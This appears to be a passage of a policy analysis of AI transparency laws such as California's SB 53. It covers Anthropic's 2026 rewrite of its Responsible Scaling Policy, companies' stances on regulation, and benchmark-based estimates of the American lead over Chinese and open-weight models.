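If competition is wearing down developers' safety promises, their safety frameworks should have become weaker. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, two months after endorsing SB 53's rules as achievable practices that responsible developers already followed.

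| Subject | Before February 2026 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| Protecting model weights from hackers backed by a state | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
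| Reporting | System cards for new models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals |
| A rival's better safeguards | No commitment | A promise to make a significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic weakened its promises about the future and disclosed more about the present, without lowering any safeguard already in use. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this hasn't happened yet, so Anthropic weakened its promises because of what it expected rivals to do. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions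 to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second broadened the exception. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge the change.

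These clauses put the first game into writing, since a company that adopts one promises to take care if its rivals do too. Anthropic's current policy, for example, includes stronger commitments that apply only when the company is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such a promise works only if developers can see one another's safeguards, which published frameworks partly reveal. But a company can also use a rival's published framework to justify lowering its own safeguards.

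Williams and Freund were at first negative about the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, but came to think it was better for the company to be honest than to leave in place promises it wouldn't follow. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he appreciates its honesty. Anthropic later acted more cautiously than the new text required when it chose to postpone pretraining its next model in November.

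SB 53's rules on changing a framework probably didn't apply when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pause commitment. When the law took effect, Anthropic created a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The legal duty to follow a framework and justify changes covers the compliance document, while Anthropic's more ambitious plans and recommendations are mostly in the voluntary one. Anthropic had argued that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. It dropped the pause commitment openly and explained the decision at length, but it did so by choice.

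Other companies could use the same two-document arrangement, putting the minimum in the legal document, where breaking a promise can lead to a fine, and their ambitions in one they can rewrite freely. Anthropic published four versions of its voluntary policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. Its list of versions includes marked-up comparisons with the previous text for several of the smaller updates, but not for the February rewrite.

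Evidence about other developers is much more limited. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a large developer weakening the framework SB 53 requires and publishing the mandatory justification, so it's unclear how much such a justification would reveal. One company's voluntary policy can't establish a trend, but it shows that competition can weaken a safety promise while a disclosure law is in force.

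### What companies' positions reveal

Companies know their own costs better than outsiders do, so their support or opposition is evidence about those costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Two trade groups opposed the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended further. The Assembly committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments published only days earlier, so these positions may overstate the opposition to the final text.

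Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Its refusal is weak evidence about SB 53, because the Code requires much more, including compulsory evaluations. Meta also releases some open-weight models, and developers can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's support is that the law costs it very little, which fits the earlier estimates of staff time and the fact that Anthropic already published most of what the law requires. A less flattering explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Large firms can spread a fixed cost over more revenue than challengers can, so they may welcome rules that newcomers can't afford.

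SB 53's design doesn't fit well with the charge that it protects incumbents by burdening start-ups. Its revenue threshold spares start-ups the heavier duties, and Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would also exempt smaller developers. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have asked for a lower threshold. Trade groups such as CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, would also have had less reason to object to a law that mainly protected incumbents.

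The law could still disadvantage a large rival that discloses less. If compliance costs $562,000, as in the earlier worked example, and Anthropic already does nine tenths of the work, Anthropic would pay about $56,000 more, while a rival starting from nothing would pay the full amount. The difference of roughly $500,000 is 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, too little to keep anyone out of the market.

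The charge is more plausible for stricter rules that might follow, such as licences or limits on open-weight models. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A rule restricting those models would directly protect American sales, while a duty to publish a safety framework would do little to stop them.

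The people who write the rules also move between government, research and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the *California Report* behind SB 53, now works at Anthropic. The guide to the law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists him among its writers, along with an adviser who has since joined OpenAI and another writer who has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. All three finished their work on the guide before changing jobs. Rule-writers who expect to work for a developer may be reluctant to propose rules it would dislike, though these moves don't prove that anyone bent the rules.

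The games suggest another reason a company might support a transparency law. In both, developers do better if everyone is careful than if everyone cuts corners. A developer that wants to be careful but fears falling behind would therefore gain from a law that also binds its rivals, and would support it even if complying were somewhat burdensome. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its decision to drop the pause commitment are consistent with this, because in both cases the company wanted its own restraint to depend on its competitors' restraint.

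## The gap with Chinese developers since the laws took effect

Most estimates from 2026 put American developers' lead over Chinese developers at between two and eight months. Since SB 53 took effect in January, that lead has shrunk on some measures and grown on another. It changes so much for other reasons that a delay of a few days caused by a disclosure law would not be detectable.

### How to measure a lead in months

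Researchers measure a capability gap as the time between a new model and the first competing model that was as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, the best of which are currently Chinese, trail closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to do as well, had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release and then drops, so the measurement date alone can change the result by a month.

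The choice of tests matters even more. There are at least four different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lags behind the frontier. One comes from DeepSeek's own results and another from an online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Two more come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured the model's hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested it in five subjects.

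| Who measured | Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Its own choice | About 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests, some of them not public | About 8 months |

Developers can train for public tests, and the questions can end up in their training data by accident. CAISI settled on its list of tests beforehand and included some that developers can't see. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs, V4 Pro solved 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, also found a larger gap on private tests.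 Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Private tests probably predict how a model will do on new work better than public tests do. But outsiders can't check them, and CAISI is part of a government that wants America to be ahead.

CAISI combines its test results by giving each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

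Two models can have similar raw scores even when one is months ahead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models has largely closed (Caixin Global, 2026). But some tests have become too easy to separate the leaders. On one of CAISI's mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent, and a three-point difference near the top of the scale reveals little about which model is months ahead.

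Another way to measure the gap is to compare the length of the tasks models can finish, based on how long those tasks take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and 1.74 times is about four fifths of a doubling, so the open models were about 4.4 months behind. Open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, they would catch up in about 11 months, but a small change in either trend would change that forecast a great deal.

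All these measures except CAISI's compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo is open and American, while Alibaba sells access to some of its strongest models without publishing the weights. Epoch AI has compared the two countries directly using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American.

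### The same measures before and after January 2026

A few groups have published comparable figures from before and after SB 53 took effect. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index, and Raschka's list goes back to 2024.

| Measure | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, Edwards and Emberson | 3 months on average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months on average, January to May |
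| General ability at release, Raschka | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| General ability, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) | 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Hacking, UK AISI | 6 to 10 months, models from January to September 2025 | 4 to 7 months, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 |

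If the laws were causing American developers to lose ground, the gap should have narrowed. It did narrow in UK AISI's figures and the online tracker's. Edwards and Emberson found that it grew from about seven points on the index to eight in the first five months of the year. By 1 September it was down to five points, according to Mozilla.

The gap also began narrowing before the law took effect. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap at around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a year before SB 53 took effect. Some of the more recent narrowing came from a single model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The Interconnects newsletter post *Kimi K3* estimated that it had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

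The latest figure for hacking looks worse for China. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 comparison for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

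But the six-to-seven-month gap is measured up to October, while UK AISI counted from each model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. If it kept to that schedule, the model was four to six months behind when it became available to download, in line with UK AISI's result. There is no good evidence that the hacking gap widened in between.

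### Why the comparison can't isolate the laws

Many things besides SB 53 changed between 2025 and 2026, and several of them probably affected the gap more.

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones, partly because of American export controls. One estimate puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations and training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, a ratio of 86 to 1. A change in the export rules, or a large smuggled shipment, could change the gap by months. Distillation narrows the gap, and American companies' success in blocking it varies.

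Chinese developers have also become better at their work. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to scaling up familiar ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. A later Interconnects post, *GLM-5.3*, suggests that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at what it does. Neither explanation involves American disclosure rules.

Developers' release decisions also affect the measured gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for those two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. That is twice the seven-day delay assumed for SB 53, and no American law required it. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because Raschka's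 method counts from the day the weights come out, each wait makes the Chinese model look later.

American companies also hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company finishes a model in June and releases it in August, and a Chinese developer matches it in November, the public gap is three months but the real gap is five. If companies have become more cautious about releasing their strongest models, the public gap will have shrunk without China catching up.

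The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A developer that stays 10 points behind is a year behind if the leaders gain 10 points a year, but only six months behind if they gain 20.

### How large an effect would have to be to show

The five lags in Raschka's list average 107 days but range from 64 to 175, with a standard deviation of about 46 days. With that much variation, a comparison of five releases from before the law with five from after it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, only if the law shifted the gap by roughly 80 days. That is about three-quarters of the average gap.

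Detecting a 28-day shift would take about 42 releases on each side, and detecting a seven-day shift would take nearly 680. At ten major open-weight releases a year, that is about four years for the 28-day shift and almost 70 for the seven-day shift. The calculation assumes that the five releases are a representative sample, although two of them are American. Five releases are also too few to estimate the spread precisely, but it would have to be several times smaller to make a one-week effect detectable.

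The result is similar on Epoch AI's index. According to its trend analysis, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven days of progress is about 0.3 points and 28 days about 1.1. These conversions are rough. Edwards and Emberson found that an eight-point gap corresponded to four months, which implies faster progress and would raise the figures to about 0.5 and 1.9.

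Either way, the uncertainty in a single score is much larger. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range runs from below GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, to level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The uncertainty about the gap is smaller, because many models were scored on the same tests and probably share some of the error, but it is still too large for an effect of one or two points to be detectable.

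### Compliance and delay beside a 90-day gap

Since nobody can observe the effect, the best available method is to convert the estimated costs into days and compare them with a gap of about 90 days. That takes several assumptions:

- The developer's budget equals its revenue, and every dollar of compliance comes out of work on new models.
- A developer that spends 1 percent less progresses 1 percent more slowly.
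- The developer releases four models a year, and the law delays each by seven days.
- Chinese developers bear none of these costs and would release their models on the same dates whatever American companies did.

| Case | Ground lost after one year | Share of a 90-day gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,810 staff hours ($562,000), developer with $67 billion in revenue | 4 minutes | Almost nothing |
| Team of ten, lawyers and auditor ($6.16 million), same developer | 48 minutes | 0.04% |
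| The same $6.16 million, developer with $500 million in revenue | 4.5 days | 5% |
| Release delay that never carries over to the next model | 7 days | 8% |
| Release delay, a fifth of which carries over | 11 days | 12% |
| Release delay that carries over in full | 28 days | 31% |

The first two assumptions overstate the compliance costs, because frontier developers typically spend more than they earn and the last 1 percent of a budget usually adds less than 1 percent of the progress. Even with these overestimates, compliance spending matters only for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, and such a company rarely leads the competition with China.

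The delay cases are more serious. If each delay carried over in full, a 90-day lead would disappear in a little over three years. That is very unlikely because training continues during a delay, and the seven-day case is more realistic.

The result also depends on the assumption that the gap is 90 days. If it is eight months, as CAISI estimates, a seven-day delay is 3 percent of the gap and a 28-day delay is 12 percent.

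### The argument that the rules help China

The most detailed recent version of this argument is about the EU and comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear most of the Act's costs because they supply most of Europe's AI. American chatbots get more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese chatbots get 0.03 percent. Chinese firms can therefore put more of their money into research and into markets in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

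Nagrath's strongest point is that fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue from everything it sells. Microsoft took in $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which for Microsoft would be $8.5 billion, or about two thirds of its expected AI revenue. A company that sold only AI models and had $13 billion in revenue would risk a fine of at most $390 million.

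However, a company pays a fine only if it breaks the rules, and Nagrath doesn't estimate what it costs to follow them or how many months they take off the American lead. Much of the article concerns high-risk systems in fields such as health care and policing, which the disclosure duties for frontier models don't cover. The argument is also weakened by the reason Chinese firms escape the costs, which is that they have almost no European customers. An American firm that found the rules too expensive could do the same by leaving Europe. American firms have stayed, which suggests that the market is worth more to them than the cost of compliance.

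The Trump administration makes a broader argument. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommends that federal agencies limit AI funding to states whose rules might get in the way. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome. On 21 September Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat. None of these statements estimates how much ground developers have lost because of the state laws.

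The administration has also accepted delays because of security concerns. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, officials considered requiring companies to prove their models were safe before release, according to CSIS, but the order they issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. An export directive that month completely cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable, which hurts a developer's sales far more than publishing a transparency report does.

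### The argument that China follows the American pace

A September 2026 analysis reaches the opposite conclusion, that stronger American regulation would slow China down. ChinaTechNews summarised it in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) without naming its author. The analysis argues that China relies on distilling American models, so its progress would slow if America's did. The summary cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who attributes this reliance to China's limited computing power, estimated at a tenth of America's.

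How much a delay to American models narrows the gap depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American releases. Suppose a law delays every American model by 28 days. If Chinese developers don't rely on American models at all, the gap shrinks by 28 days. If half of their progress relies on American models, Chinese models come out 14 days later and the gap shrinks by 14 days. The gap stays the same only if Chinese developers rely on American models completely. Their reliance is therefore a reason to expect regulation to reduce the American lead by less, but not to expect the lead to grow.

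Some evidence supports the idea that Chinese developers advance by learning from American releases. Epoch AI's minimum gap of four months between the two countries fits the idea that they need time to learn from each one. GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview on hacking in October, six months after Anthropic had limited access to that model. But GLM-5.3 was also behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, so restricted access can't be the whole explanation. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, but a steady trend would be expected whether Chinese developers were learning from American releases or working competently on their own.

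Both sides are arguing about regulation that slows American companies substantially. If SB 53 delays a release by a week at most, they disagree only about whether the gap shrinks by a week or by somewhat less.

### What Chinese developers have to disclose

Nagrath's point that Chinese firms face no comparable burden applies to Europe, but they do face rules at home. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service to the public could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Inspectors can make the company explain the source, scale and type of its training data. In practice regulators have expected registration before a public launch, so a Chinese company, unlike a Californian one, may have to wait for officials before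 it launches. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

China's disclosure rules mostly serve the state's control of information. Developers disclose to the regulator, and the public sees little more than an entry in a register. No Chinese law seems to require developers to publish a safety framework or the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

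SB 53 barely applies to Chinese developers, more because of its thresholds than its geographic scope. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, after doubling every year since 2022. At that rate, Z.ai would pass the law's $500 million revenue threshold in 2028, and the law's heavier duties could apply to it from 2029 if it had also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by then. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that its Qwen3-Max was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of the law's compute threshold.

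The European threshold of 10^25 is easier to reach, and Qwen3-Max appears to have crossed it. Epoch AI's estimates put DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 below it, though newer, larger Chinese models may be above it. Nagrath cites a count of 12 developers that have probably passed the threshold, of which seven are American, one is European and four are from elsewhere. The Commission could demand documents from a Chinese developer and restrict its model if it refused. That threat is weak against a company with almost no European sales, and the Commission can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

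### European developers

For a European company such as Mistral, the main foreign rivals are American. The EU's rules bind every model on the European market, so they give OpenAI no advantage over Mistral there, and the late American releases that GovAI recorded may help European firms a little. The fixed cost is a heavier burden for a smaller company, and Mistral can't escape it by leaving Europe as an American firm could. But Europe was far behind before the Code existed. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Nagrath cites, counted 40 notable American models and three European ones, and the disclosure duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.
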